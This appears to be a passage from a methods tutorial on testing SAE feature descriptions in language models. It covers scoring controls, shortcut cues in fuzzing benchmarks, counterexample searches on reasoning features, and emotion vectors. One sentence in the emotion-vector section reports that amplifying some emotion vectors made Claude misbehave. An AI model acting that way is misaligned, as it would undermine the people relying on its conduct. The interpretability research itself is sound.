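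Another attempt, described in a forum post, decoded only complete activation vectors. For each of 40 SAE features, its author took the five top-activating passages, cut each off at the token where the feature was most active, and decoded the vector there. A labelling model then read the five descriptions and wrote one label. The labels were tested on how well they distinguished passages ranked sixth to fifteenth from passages where the feature was inactive. They did about as well as labels written from the five passages themselves, but both kinds were close to chance. The experiment therefore gives no reason to prefer decoded descriptions, and the test may have been faulty.

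Many of the decoded labels described syntax, such as unfinished phrases. These labels may have little to do with the features, because every passage stopped at the token of interest and the standard warm start prompts Claude to say what must come next. The verbalizer therefore probably writes about unfinished phrases wherever it is used.

A comparison group would show whether the verbalizer mentions a theme regardless of the feature. For the doubt feature, the researcher could have the verbalizer describe the activations at 100 randomly chosen tokens where the feature is active and at 100 tokens from similar text where it is not. A judge who doesn't know which group each description came from would then mark the ones that mention uncertainty. Counts of 60 and 15 would indicate that the theme is associated with the feature, while counts of 60 and 58 would indicate that the verbalizer mentions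 uncertainty most of the time, whether or not the feature is active.

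## Scoring a description and checking the score against controls

A description of the doubt feature, blind or not, is a prediction about text that the describer hasn't seen. Researchers usually test the description by giving it to another language model, the scorer, which uses it to predict where the feature is active in new passages. The score measures how accurate these predictions are. But a high score can also come from how the test passages were prepared, and some scores barely fall when a description is far too broad.

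### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

In **simulation**, the scorer predicts the feature's activation at every token. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the true activations:

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²)

Here a is the true activation at a token, p is the prediction, ā and p̄ are their averages, and the sums run over all tokens in all the test passages. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 means no linear relationship. Here are two sets of predictions for the sentence from the first section:

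| Token | I | think | the | train | might | be | late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 2.1 | 0 | 0 | 4.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Predicted from "expressions of uncertainty" | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted from "public transport" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The first description scores 0.95 and the second scores −0.36. The predictions can be on any scale, because multiplying them all by a positive number doesn't change the correlation.

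**Detection** is cheaper. The scorer sees a whole passage without marks and says whether the feature is active anywhere in it. A common summary is balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of active passages judged active + share of inactive passages judged inactive)

If the scorer accepts 8 of 10 active passages and rejects 9 of 10 inactive ones, the balanced accuracy is (0.8 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.85. A scorer that always answers yes gets 0.5.

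In **fuzzing**, each passage has some marked tokens, and the scorer judges whether those tokens fit the description. "I **think** the train **might be** late" is a correct item for the doubt feature. "The **shop** is **open**" is an incorrect item, because the feature is inactive in that sentence and the marks are arbitrary. If the scorer accepts 9 of 10 correct items and 3 of 10 incorrect ones, the balanced accuracy is 0.8. Fuzzing can catch a description that gets the topic right but the tokens wrong. If most of the active passages happened to be about late trains, the description "late trains" would do well at detection but badly at fuzzing, because "might be" has nothing to do with trains.

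### Passing the test without the description

Neuronpedia, the public catalogue of features, stores the results of many fuzzing tests. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 of these tests, covering 500 randomly chosen features of the small model GPT-2. Chen found that answering yes if the ninth token is marked gets nearly all the items right, without using the description or the text. This rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while the language models that had the descriptions averaged 0.838.

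The rule works because of how the software prepares the passages. Each active passage is a 17-token window centred on the feature's highest activation, so the ninth token is nearly always marked. An inactive passage has no such peak, so a program picks tokens to mark. It restarts its random number generator for each passage, so it always marks the same positions, which almost never include the ninth. It also marks more tokens, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9 in active passages. A rule that used only the number of marks reached 0.969.

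Neuronpedia doesn't save the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them from the code. If the program actually chose the positions in inactive passages at random, the ninth-token rule would score about 0.88, which is not clearly better than the language models. The score for the rule based on the number of marks would not change.

Other software has similar flaws. EleutherAI's current pipeline always marks the same position in inactive passages, and answering yes whenever that position is unmarked gives a balanced accuracy of 0.978. The pipeline also takes 10 of each feature's 50 test passages from those it has already shown to the describer.

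A different weakness of simulation is that a scorer can get a respectable correlation by recognising the relevant passages, without identifying which tokens in them matter. OpenAI's test sets for neurons mix the passages that most activate a neuron with random ones, and the published files list the five top passages first. Predicting 1 throughout those five and 0 everywhere else gives an average correlation of 0.227 across 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions from the descriptions. GPT-4 didn't see the order of the passages, so it can't have used this rule.

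Chen separates these two skills by splitting the correlation into a part within passages and a part between them:

r = r_w × √(1 − e²) × √(1 − f²) + r_b × e × f

The first term depends on r_w, the correlation after subtracting each passage's average, and the second depends on r_b, the correlation between the passages' true and predicted averages. The share of variance that lies between passages is e² for the true activations and f² for the predictions. If the first term is close to zero, the description has helped the scorer find relevant passages but not the relevant tokens within them.

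None of this shows that the language models exploited the cues. On an earlier set of 50 features, the ninth-token rule and the right answer differed on only 16 items per scorer, and the models mostly gave the right answer. But a scorer can learn to exploit how the passages were prepared. Chen trained a small model to predict activations on Neuronpedia's passages, and a version trained without descriptions reached 83% of the full version's score.

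### The shuffled-description control

The simplest way to check whether a scorer is using the doubt feature's description is to replace it with descriptions of other features and keep everything else the same, including the passages. If the score stays high, it doesn't depend on what the description says.

Chen ran this control on passages without the position cue, using 64-token windows of web text for each of 49 features. The highest activation could fall anywhere in a window. Jev, a commercial model, predicted the activations with an average correlation of 0.331 when given the right descriptions and 0.013 when given shuffled ones. The best rule based on a single position, the same for all features, reached 0.015. About 0.29 of Jev's 0.331 came from variation within passages, so Jev was mostly identifying the right tokens. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, scored 0.194 with the right descriptions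 and 0.019 with shuffled ones.

On Neuronpedia's centred passages, Jev's average score for the same 49 features was 0.478, and 44 of them scored higher there than on the natural windows. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.73, and Chen's preregistered test did not show that the centring cue changes the features' ranking.

This does not show that the order is safe. When Chen tried the test on artificial scores, it detected reordering only when the cue had a weight of at least about 60%, so it could easily miss a smaller effect. The two sets of passages also differ in length and in their share of inactive text, so the cue may not explain the whole drop from 0.478 to 0.331. Stored scores still seem reasonable for shortlisting features, but their absolute values mean little.

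For the doubt feature, 19 shuffled descriptions would be enough for a simple test. If the real description outscores all of them, the p-value is 1/20, or 5%, by the same calculation as for shuffled labels. The researcher should read any shuffled description that scores well before counting it as a failure. Different features can share a meaning, and a description such as "hedging in scientific papers" may score well because it is partly right.

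Fuzzing also needs marks that follow the same pattern in active and inactive passages, so each inactive passage can take its marks from a randomly chosen active one. A rule that uses only the marks would then have an expected balanced accuracy of exactly 0.5. Chen proved this but did not build such a test.

### Descriptions that are too broad

A description can score higher than every shuffled one and still be far too broad. Suppose the doubt feature is active on 1,000 of a million passages, and its description fits those 1,000 and another 1,000 on which the feature is inactive. Half of the passages that the description fits are mistakes, but they make up only 0.1% of the inactive passages, so the balanced accuracy is 0.9995. A detection test with ten random inactive passages has about a 1% chance of including any of the mistakes.

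Oikarinen and colleagues add wrong labels in one of their checks to expose this problem. Balanced accuracy fell noticeably for only 54% of neurons. AUROC, the ranking measure from the previous section, is also commonly used to summarize detection and fuzzing results, and it fell noticeably for 59%. Only five of the 18 scores they compared passed both this check and the one with deleted labels: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union and the area under the precision–recall curve. In the example above, F1 would drop to 0.67.

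They also tested the scores on neurons whose function they already knew, such as those in the final layer of an image classifier. They measured how well each score ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones, with 1 as a perfect result. Correlation did best, averaging 0.88. But the choice of inputs matters as much as the choice of formula, because correlation's result fell to 0.66 when half of the test inputs came from those that most activated the neuron, as in most simulation tests.

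A researcher can test a description on a large uniform sample and report F1 or correlation, but a rare feature requires a great many passages. A smaller test can use hard negatives, which are passages that resemble the active ones but don't activate the feature. For the doubt feature, these might include confident forecasts, polite requests and text that activates similar features. Hard negatives will lower the score of almost any description, so two scores are comparable only if the negatives came from the same procedure.

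Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, used negatives that activate other features. Their test doesn't use a description. A person or model tries to pick out the intruder, the one passage in five on which a feature is not active. The intruder has randomly placed marks, about as many as the active passages have on average, so the number of marks does little to identify it. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

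The researchers took the test themselves on 56 features from a small model. Their accuracy averaged 65%, and 78% when the passages came from the top tenth of activations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to do well or badly on the same features as they did, with a rank correlation of 0.85.

The intruder test helps explain a low description score. If people can spot the intruder but the description predicts badly, the feature probably has a pattern that the description misses, so it is worth trying another description. If people can't spot the intruder, there may be no pattern to describe. The intruders activated some other feature, but not necessarily a similar one, so the test doesn't show whether people could distinguish doubt from, say, prediction.

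### Scores that change when the passages change

A different sample of passages can also change the score. Van der Ben and colleagues tested this with the models Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They scored the same features on four corpora (the Pile, C4, Wikipedia and code). They also drew five random samples from a single corpus, each with ten of the 100 passages that most activated a feature. Along with simulation, detection and fuzzing, they used a score called purity, which measures whether the passages with the highest activations are the ones that fit the description.

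Their main measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

Suppose the features' underlying scores have a variance of 0.04. If repeated scores of one feature have a variance of 0.01, the ICC is 0.04 / 0.05 = 0.8, and a feature that scores well once will probably do so again. If the repeated scores have a variance of 0.12, the ICC is 0.25. By the convention that van der Ben and colleagues follow, anything under 0.5 is poor. All 16 of their values for corpus and draw were lower than that:

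| Score | Corpus, Pythia | Corpus, Apertus | Draw, Pythia | Draw, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.03 | 0.16 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Detection | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Fuzzing | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Purity | 0.12 | 0.11 | −0.01 | −0.08 |

The estimate can fall slightly below zero when features show no detectable lasting differences. Changing the describer affected detection scores less, with an ICC of 0.75 for Pythia and 0.85 for Apertus. Rewording the descriptions hardly affected simulation scores (0.86 and 0.93) but changed fuzzing scores a lot (0.24 and 0.27), which is worrying because the paraphrases were supposed to keep the meaning.

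The descriptions changed much less than the scores. For one Pythia feature, all five draws led to nearly identical descriptions, with an average similarity of 0.96 (1 means identical). The feature's simulation score still ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while its detection score stayed at 0.65. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the noise comes from the test passages. This is convincing for that feature but less clear for comparisons between corpora, where the average similarity was 0.82–0.84, because unrelated sentences can also score highly on such measures.

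Small test sets are probably a large part of the problem. With ten active and ten inactive passages, a detection score has a standard error of up to about 0.1, which is roughly as large as the differences between features in this study. Using a hundred passages of each kind would reduce that error to about a third of its size.

The simulation results may have another cause. Pythia's features averaged 0.52 in one draw and −0.12 in another. Picking different passages for each of more than 200 features should barely change their average, so something that affected all the features at once probably also changed between draws. The published prompt also calls for one number per text, although the paper defines the score token by token. I would be cautious about applying these simulation figures to other pipelines.

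Domain-specific features make the corpus results harder to interpret. A feature for Python error messages should score well on code but may score poorly on Wikipedia, where it is active on only a few odd passages. That would lower the ICC even if both scores were accurate. But specialisation can't be the whole explanation, given the disagreement between the Pile and C4 mentioned earlier. For a single feature, it is clearest to report a separate score for each corpus along with the number of active passages it contained, since a low score based on four Wikipedia passages is only weak evidence against the description.

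### Good descriptions of an untrained model

Even a stable, accurate description doesn't show that the model learned the concept. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights, which had learned nothing from text. They had Llama 3.1 70B describe 100 features from each SAE and score the descriptions by fuzzing.

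For the largest model, the scores from the trained and random versions overlapped. They were further apart for smaller models. In another control, the researchers replaced each token's input with fresh random noise every time the token appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance. This shows that the fuzzing test can produce low scores, even though it didn't for random weights.

This is plausibly because a random network still treats the same word consistently. If "might" always enters the network as the same list of numbers, an SAE can find a feature that is active on "might". The description "the word *might*" is then correct and scores well, even though the network has learned nothing.

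Heap and colleagues did find a difference in how the features' activity was spread over tokens. They measured it by entropy:

H = −Σ q × log₂ q

where q is a token's share of the feature's total activation in its top passages. A feature that is active only on "might" has an entropy of 0. In the example sentence, "think", "might" and "be" have shares of 28%, 61% and 11%, so the entropy is about 1.3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers. Features from random models tended to have lower entropy and stayed tied to one or a few tokens. High entropy isn't proof of an abstract concept, however, because the features in the noise control had high entropy too.

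A high score is evidence that someone can describe the feature's activity, but not that the model learned the concept or uses it. Anyone citing average scores as evidence of what an SAE has found should run the same pipeline on a randomised model, in addition to the random-direction control, which uses the trained model.

A researcher with only one feature can run a simpler check by scoring a description that names a single word. If "the word *might*" predicts the doubt feature as well as "expressions of uncertainty" does, the score gives her no reason to prefer the more interesting description.

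### A second model and human experts

If the same model writes and scores a description, it may interpret its own wording in a way that others wouldn't. To check for this, two models from different developers can each write a description and score both. Suppose model A's description scores 0.85 with A and 0.65 with B, while B's description scores 0.85 with both. B can do the task, so the problem is probably A's wording.

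In *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) carried out part of this check on SAE features from a medical search system. MedGemma wrote the descriptions and predicted which texts would activate each feature. The correlation between its predictions and the features' actual activity averaged 0.44 on new texts from the original corpus and 0.23 to 0.33 on five other medical corpora. Two more models then made predictions from the same descriptions, and their correlations were also all positive. One was Gemma 3, on which MedGemma is based, so only the other, a Qwen model, provides a fairly independent check.

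They also asked five medical experts to predict whether features would be active on 30 passages, half of which were active. The experts' averaged answers correlated at 0.81 with the truth and were right for 27 passages. In all three mistakes, the experts judged an active passage inactive.

This looks far better than the automated result, but the features were not typical. Bouchacourt and Brison drew 30 at random from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores, while the SAE in their main experiments has 3,072 features. Averaging five people's answers also removes some individual errors. The study therefore provides good evidence that experts can understand the best descriptions, but very little evidence about the rest. With only 30 passages, the 95% interval for the experts' accuracy is wide, roughly 73–98%. A random sample of all the features, or equal numbers with high, middling and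 low scores, would have been more informative.

### A minimum set of controls

For a single feature, most of these controls need only a few more runs of the same test. The doubt feature's results might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Detection test, 100 active and 100 inactive passages | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| The blind description | 0.86 |
| 19 shuffled descriptions | 0.52 on average, 0.61 at most |
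| Best rule that uses neither description nor text | 0.53 |
| "The word *might*" | 0.71 |
| The blind description, with hard negatives | 0.68 |
| The blind description, over five draws of passages | 0.82 to 0.89 |
| The blind description, with a second scorer | 0.83 |

The description scores much higher than the shuffled descriptions and the single word, and changing the draw or the scorer has little effect on the result. But its score drops from 0.86 to 0.68 with hard negatives, a weakness that the 0.86 alone would not reveal. If most of the extra errors are confident forecasts, the description is probably too broad, or the scorer is applying it too loosely.

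The rule in the third row should use only things like a passage's length, its position in the list and where the marks are. Before seeing the results, the researcher should write down the rules she will try. For simulation, she should also report the part of the correlation that comes from within passages.

van der Ben and colleagues recommend reporting the corpus and its size, how many active passages there were and how the researcher selected them, the number of draws, the describer's name and version, and at least one measure of stability. They treat an ICC below 0.5 as a warning. The ICC compares features with one another, so it requires a sample of them, and for a single feature the range over several draws has to do instead. I would add the scorer's name and version, the prompts, the way the software cut and marked the passages, and the source of the negatives, because Chen's ninth-token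 rule would have been much easier to spot if Neuronpedia had saved the marks.

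## Searching for counterexamples to the description

Once the doubt feature has a written description and a score, the researcher can go back to writing her own prompts. Earlier, she could have arrived at the description by choosing prompts that fit her hypothesis, but now the description is fixed and she writes each prompt to try to prove it wrong. She has to write these prompts herself because most corpora contain few examples that distinguish doubt from the concepts most easily confused with it.

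### Two kinds of counterexample

A description can fail in two ways:

- **The feature is active without the concept.** "You might want to close the door" is a polite request and expresses no doubt. If the feature is active on it, the description is wrong about exclusivity.
- **The concept is there but the feature is silent.** "Your guess is as good as mine" expresses doubt without any of the usual words. If the feature stays at zero, the description is wrong about response.

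To test whether the feature represents doubt, the researcher checks whether it activates on prompts that use the typical words without expressing doubt, and whether it still activates on prompts that express doubt in different words.

A single counterexample refutes a label only if the label allows no exceptions. Most labels describe a tendency, so the share of attempts that produce a counterexample matters more than whether any did. The researcher also has to decide beforehand how much activation counts as a counterexample. If the feature reaches 8 on the passages that activate it most, an activation of 6 on a polite request that the label rules out is a serious problem, while 0.3 is probably not.

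### A test of "reasoning" features

The largest search of this kind concerns features that seem to represent reasoning. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) first used contrastive selection. They compared 1,000 passages of reasoning (either worked solutions to hard maths problems or reasoned answers to general questions) with 1,000 passages of ordinary text from the Pile, and kept the 100 features with the highest Cohen's d. They did this in 22 configurations, which differed in the model, layer, reasoning dataset or ranking measure.

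A candidate counted as a genuine reasoning feature only if it was much more active on reasoning than on other text, stayed inactive on non-reasoning text that contained phrases typical of reasoning, such as "therefore", and stayed active when a paraphrase changed the wording but kept the reasoning.

They tested typical phrases by token insertion. They found the words and short phrases that activated each feature most, and inserted a few of them into passages that contained no reasoning. They tried eight ways of doing this, such as placing three words at the start or scattering them through the text. For each method, they compared 500 altered passages with 500 unaltered ones, and they classified the feature by the method with the largest effect.

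In the 14 main configurations, insertion raised the activation of 45–90% of the candidates. Adding up the published counts gives this breakdown of the 1,400 candidates:

| Effect of the best insertion | Cohen's d | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.8 or more | 44% |
| Medium | 0.5 to 0.8 | 12% |
| Small | 0.2 to 0.5 | 18% |
| Negligible | below 0.2, or not significant | 26% |

If activations followed a bell curve, a small effect (d = 0.2) would mean that a random altered passage had a higher activation than a random unaltered one 56% of the time, compared with 50% for no effect. At d = 0.8, the figure would be 71%. The effect also depends on the model, and in two Gemma 2 models, insertion had a large effect on at most 8% of the candidates.

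Ma and colleagues then examined the features on which insertion had a negligible effect, up to 20 from each configuration. They gave a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, each feature's top tokens and some reasoning passages with the activations marked. Gemini generated a hypothesis about what the feature responds to and wrote five candidate counterexamples of each kind. The process ran for up to ten rounds, stopping early once three counterexamples of each kind had worked.

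The thresholds depended on the feature's highest activation on the original reasoning passages. If that maximum was 10, a text without reasoning counted as a counterexample when it activated the feature above 5, and a paraphrase of a reasoning passage counted when the feature's activation stayed below 0.5.

Finally, Gemini classified each feature using all the results. None of the 248 features in the main configurations or the 126 in the other eight configurations met the criteria for reasoning.

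One of the 248, feature 14872 in a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, was active on a passage about sharing 17 sweets between two children. The passage noted that nobody can be given half a sweet, then continued "I need to consider the whole". Gemini suggested that the feature responds to first-person planning, such as "I need to" and "I should". The feature was strongly active on a text Gemini wrote in that style about assembling a bookshelf. It was barely active when Gemini rewrote the sweets problem without the first person but kept the division and the remainder.

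### Why an SAE might prefer the cue

Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect such results. Suppose every reasoning passage contains a stable cue, such as the word "wait", which always points in one direction. The rest of the reasoning varies from passage to passage, so it is spread thinly over many directions. An SAE's training penalises activations. In a simplified version with one feature per direction and a penalty of strength λ, each feature keeps only

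kept activation = max(0, size − λ/2)

where size is how far the model's list of numbers extends in that direction, ignoring its sign. The penalty therefore costs a large component little and removes a small one entirely.

Suppose the cue has size 1, the varied part has a total size of about 1, and λ is 0.4, so the cut-off is 0.2. The cue shrinks to 0.8. If the varied part is spread over four directions, each component is typically about 0.5, and about half of the varied part's energy (the sum of its squares) remains. If it is spread over 100 directions, each component is typically about 0.1, which is below the cut-off, and only about 1% of the energy remains.

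The calculation is correct and explains why SAEs tend to keep whatever stays the same across passages, but it assumes that the cue stays the same and the reasoning does not. If different pieces of reasoning shared a direction, an SAE could keep that direction as easily as it keeps "wait". Whether they do is an empirical question, and Ma and colleagues present the theory only as motivation for their experiments.

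### How much the result shows

There is good evidence that contrastive selection often finds the style of written-out reasoning, and some of it doesn't rely on counterexamples. In six layers of the Gemma 3 models, the top 100 features from the maths solutions and the top 100 from the general questions had only 11 to 32 in common. A feature for reasoning in general should usually appear in both lists.

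The stronger conclusion, that none of these features tracks reasoning, depends on several choices that made it hard to pass.

Classing each feature by the best of eight insertions probably produces few chance findings. With 500 passages on each side, less than 1% of unresponsive features would pass the lowest threshold by chance. The comparison with unaltered text is a bigger weakness. In the one configuration with a published breakdown, inserting words at the start worked best for about 70% of features. A passage that opens with three stray words is odd whatever the words are, so inserting random words would have been a useful control.

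Token insertion is also a fairer test for some concepts than for others. A good Golden Gate Bridge feature would respond to a recipe with "Golden Gate Bridge" inserted, because the text would then mention the bridge. Inserting "wait" doesn't add any reasoning, so the test is fairer for reasoning features. Using it for another concept requires checking that the inserted words don't introduce the concept themselves.

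Some of the counterexamples are also debatable. One of the texts for feature 14872 describes somebody working out which car tyre looks low, which many people would call practical reasoning. "First, I need to catch my breath", which activated another of the features, clearly involves no reasoning. Some paraphrases have the opposite problem, because they lose the reasoning in the original. One turned a passage that considers the ethical concerns of AI one by one into a flat statement that the risks are greatest in data collection. A feature for working through a question should not activate on that statement.

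Gemini wrote the counterexamples and also made the final classification. A fairer procedure would give the texts to a judge who doesn't know how the feature responded and ask which contain reasoning. Tian and colleagues had people check their generated texts in a similar way.

The definition is also strict. A feature that responds to both a typical phrase and the reasoning around it would fail, even if it carried real information about reasoning. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that reasoning may be spread over many features, or represented in a way that no single feature captures, and that their conclusions cover only features chosen by this kind of contrast. Comparing reasoned and unreasoned answers to the same questions might have produced better candidates than comparing maths solutions with the Pile, which differs from them in many ways besides reasoning.

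They also ran a small steering test, which was inconclusive. Amplifying one feature lowered accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 37.9% to 13.6%, and amplifying two others lowered it to 20.2% and 33.3%. The abstract calls these changes minimal, which doesn't fit the first two well. But strong amplification can damage a model's output whatever the feature represents, so the drops are not evidence that the features matter for reasoning.

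### What a sound feature would score

A persistent search will find exceptions to almost any label, so the result of zero out of 248 needs to be compared with the same search on features with undisputed labels. Ma and colleagues did not run that comparison.

Ten rounds allow 50 paraphrases, and the search succeeds if the feature is silent on three of them. If a feature were silent on 10% of paraphrases, the search would succeed 89% of the time. Tian and colleagues' results suggest that such rates are normal, since the features in their study were silent on an average of 6–15% of new texts. At those rates, the search would succeed between 58% and 99% of the time. Finding three silent paraphrases is therefore very weak evidence against the description.

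The speed of the search is more informative. Ma and colleagues report the number of rounds for 153 features, and 75% of those needed no more than two rounds, or at most ten candidates of each kind. A feature that did not activate on 10% of paraphrases would produce at least three failures in ten attempts only 7% of the time, so most of these features probably had a failure rate much higher than 10%.

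However, Gemini was given each feature's top tokens and could target its weak points, whereas Tian and colleagues' generator was meant to imitate the examples. Nobody knows how often a well-understood feature would fail if a model targeted its weak points.

A researcher can easily put a single feature's result in context by running the same search, with the same model and number of attempts, on a few features whose labels nobody disputes, such as one for Arabic script. If 40% of the attempts succeed against a feature labeled "doubt" and 10% against the others, that is evidence against the "doubt" label. If the rates are similar, the successes mostly reflect the language model's skill at writing awkward sentences. The comparison features should include a few with abstract labels if possible, because Arabic script is much easier to define than doubt.

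### Revising the description after a failure

Counterexamples usually suggest a better description. If the doubt feature is active on polite requests but not on "your guess is as good as mine", then "tentative wording such as *might* and *perhaps*" may fit better than "doubt".

Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, present a method for finding sentences that closely resemble a feature's active passages but should not activate it. These sentences make overly broad descriptions easier to refute. The researchers write each description as a set of components, since one phrase may not cover a feature with several meanings. They then refine the description over several rounds with a tree-based search. They report that both the components and the search improved the descriptions.

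A researcher could add a component to the description each time it fails, until it reads "doubt, polite requests and some weather forecasts". The description would then fit every prompt she has tried but might predict new ones no better than before.

Other researchers use AI agents to run the whole cycle, including writing the tests. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) starts with four possible descriptions based on the ten passages that activate a feature most. For each description, the system writes a text that should activate the feature, measures the activation, and then accepts, rejects or refines the description. It can also keep the description and try a different text. This is sensible when the first text was badly written, but without a limit on retries, a bad description could survive any number of failed tests.

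One of their features had the automatic description "English negative contractions using *n't*". The agent tested "won't" and "don't", found no activity, and narrowed the description to "can't". Another description concerned locks in computer code, which stop two parts of a program from changing the same data at once. The agent tested a sentence about turning the lock on a door, and the feature stayed at its baseline, which supported the existing description.

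Han and colleagues compared their descriptions with Neuronpedia's on 120 features from three models. They had a language model write sentences from each description alone and measured the share that activated the feature to at least half of its usual maximum. Averaged over the 12 layers they tested, this share was 0.59 for their descriptions and 0.30 for Neuronpedia's. The correlation between predicted and actual activations on held-out text differed much less, at 0.71 for theirs and 0.64 for Neuronpedia's.

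The difference between these gains is unsurprising, because the agent's own tests check the same thing as the first measure: whether text that fits the description activates the feature. A very narrow description can do well on that measure even if the feature is often active elsewhere. For example, "the word *can't*" would get a high score for a feature that responded to both "can't" and French recipes. An agent should therefore also look for text outside its description that activates the feature, and a natural corpus helps with this.

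*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) presents a system that writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not. The system ranks competing descriptions of the feature on seven measures and revises them for up to four rounds. One feature was originally described as knowledge of technology and troubleshooting, but the revised description identified informal French, which the original had missed.

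Overall, a revised description ranked first for 64% of features when GPT-4o mini did the revising, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These results don't show that revision helped in general, although Marin-Llobet and Ferrando conclude that it consistently beats a single attempt. Up to four revised descriptions competed with one original. With four revisions, a revised description would rank first 80% of the time if all five were equally good. The results for Gemini and Claude are about that level, and GPT-4o mini's is below it. Some runs may have stopped before the fourth round, which would lower the chance level a little. A fair test would compare only the final description with the original, on new text.

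The researcher should keep the original blind description on record, no matter who revises it. The revised description may be better, but it depends partly on the tests she chose, so it no longer counts as independent of her.

### When to stop

Without a stopping rule, a researcher can bias the search by testing a description she dislikes until it fails, or by revising one she likes until it passes. A description that is wrong for 10% of the prompts she writes has a 12% chance of passing a test of 20 prompts, and each revision that is wrong about as often has a similar chance.

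Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's system stops when the same description has ranked first for consecutive rounds, its average rank has improved by less than 0.5, and new prompts have revealed no further counterexamples. It also stops after a fixed maximum number of rounds. These conditions are reasonable, but they don't limit the probability of accepting a bad description.

Statisticians have tests that do, and that remain valid whenever the researcher decides to stop. Khera, in *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, applies one to the question of whether removing a feature changes the model's output. The same idea works for counterexamples:

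1. Run the search on a few features with undisputed labels and note how often an attempt succeeds. Suppose it is 10%.
2. Choose a failure rate that would make the description unacceptable, such as 25%.
3. Start a score at 1. Multiply it by 1.2 whenever the feature behaves as the description predicts, and by 0.4 whenever it doesn't. Keep separate scores for the two kinds of counterexample.
4. Accept the description when both scores have reached 60.
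5. If they haven't done so after 150 attempts of each kind, or if the failures show a clear pattern earlier, revise the description and start again from 1.
6. After three unsuccessful descriptions, report that none was adequate.

Each multiplier is the probability of an outcome for a sound feature divided by its probability for an unacceptable one. A correct prediction has a probability of 90% for a sound feature and 75% for an unacceptable one, so its multiplier is 0.90 / 0.75, or 1.2. A failure has probabilities of 10% and 25%, so its multiplier is 0.4. If the true failure rate is 25% or more, the score does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 60 is at most 1 in 60. With three descriptions, the chance of accepting an unacceptable one is therefore at most 5%. She needs 23 correct predictions to reach 60 if there are no failures, and about five more for each failure.

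The guarantee holds only if the prompts stay as hard as the ones she used on the undisputed features and a blind judge decides which of them express doubt. A description that passes still needs a new score on natural passages not used in the search. She wrote these prompts to be difficult, so their failure rate is a poor estimate of how often the description would be wrong on ordinary text.

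## Emotion vectors from written stories, tested on natural text

Emotion vectors are an example of features that researchers built from specially written texts and later ran on natural ones. An emotion vector is a direction in a model's activations that researchers take to represent one emotion, such as fear. In 2026 Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic derived 171 of them for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that their arrangement resembled the way psychologists map human emotions. They also reported that amplifying some of them could make the model misbehave. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the descriptive part of that work on Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, and then checked what the vectors respond to in 47,274 documents not written for the purpose.

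### Building a vector for each emotion

Sofroniew and colleagues did not release their stories, so Hollowell had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write new ones from the same prompt. The prompt gives a topic, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence, and an emotion for the main character to feel. It forbids the emotion's name and direct synonyms, so the story has to convey the feeling through behaviour, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts or setting. There are 12 stories for each combination of 100 topics and 171 emotions, or 205,200 in total.

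Every emotion appears equally often with every topic, so a topic such as fences can't be used to tell fear from joy. Few sets of hand-picked prompts are this well balanced. But the design doesn't cancel out Claude's writing habits. If Claude usually conveys fear with a racing heart, that cue accompanies fear across all 100 topics.

Gemma's list of numbers for each token has 4,608 entries. Hollowell averaged these lists over each story from the 50th token onward, at layer 31 of 46, and then over the 1,200 stories for each emotion. Subtracting the average over all emotions, m, from the average for emotion e gives the vector:

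vₑ = mₑ − m

This vector may still contain things that have nothing to do with emotion. To remove them, Hollowell ran Gemma on 500 deliberately unemotional dialogues and found the directions along which its activations varied most. Hollowell took enough of these directions (p₁, p₂ and so on) to cover half of the variance, and subtracted each vector's component along them:

cleaned vₑ = vₑ − (vₑ · p₁) p₁ − (vₑ · p₂) p₂ − …

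If vₑ were (3, 4) and the only direction to remove were (1, 0), the cleaned vector would be (0, 4). On Gemma, this step removed 18% of the vectors' variance. But it can only remove what varies across bland dialogues, which are unlikely to mention racing hearts.

### How the emotions are arranged

Hollowell summarised the 171 vectors with principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which they differ most, then the perpendicular direction along which they differ next most, and so on. The first component runs from unpleasant to pleasant emotions (valence) and the second from calm to agitated ones (arousal). For 45 of the emotions, Hollowell could compare the vectors' positions on these two components with human ratings that Russell and Mehrabian published in 1977.

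| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance on the first component | about 27% | 26.7% |
| Variance on the second component | about 14% | 13.4% |
| Correlation of the first with human valence ratings | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Correlation of the second with human arousal ratings | 0.66 | 0.67 |

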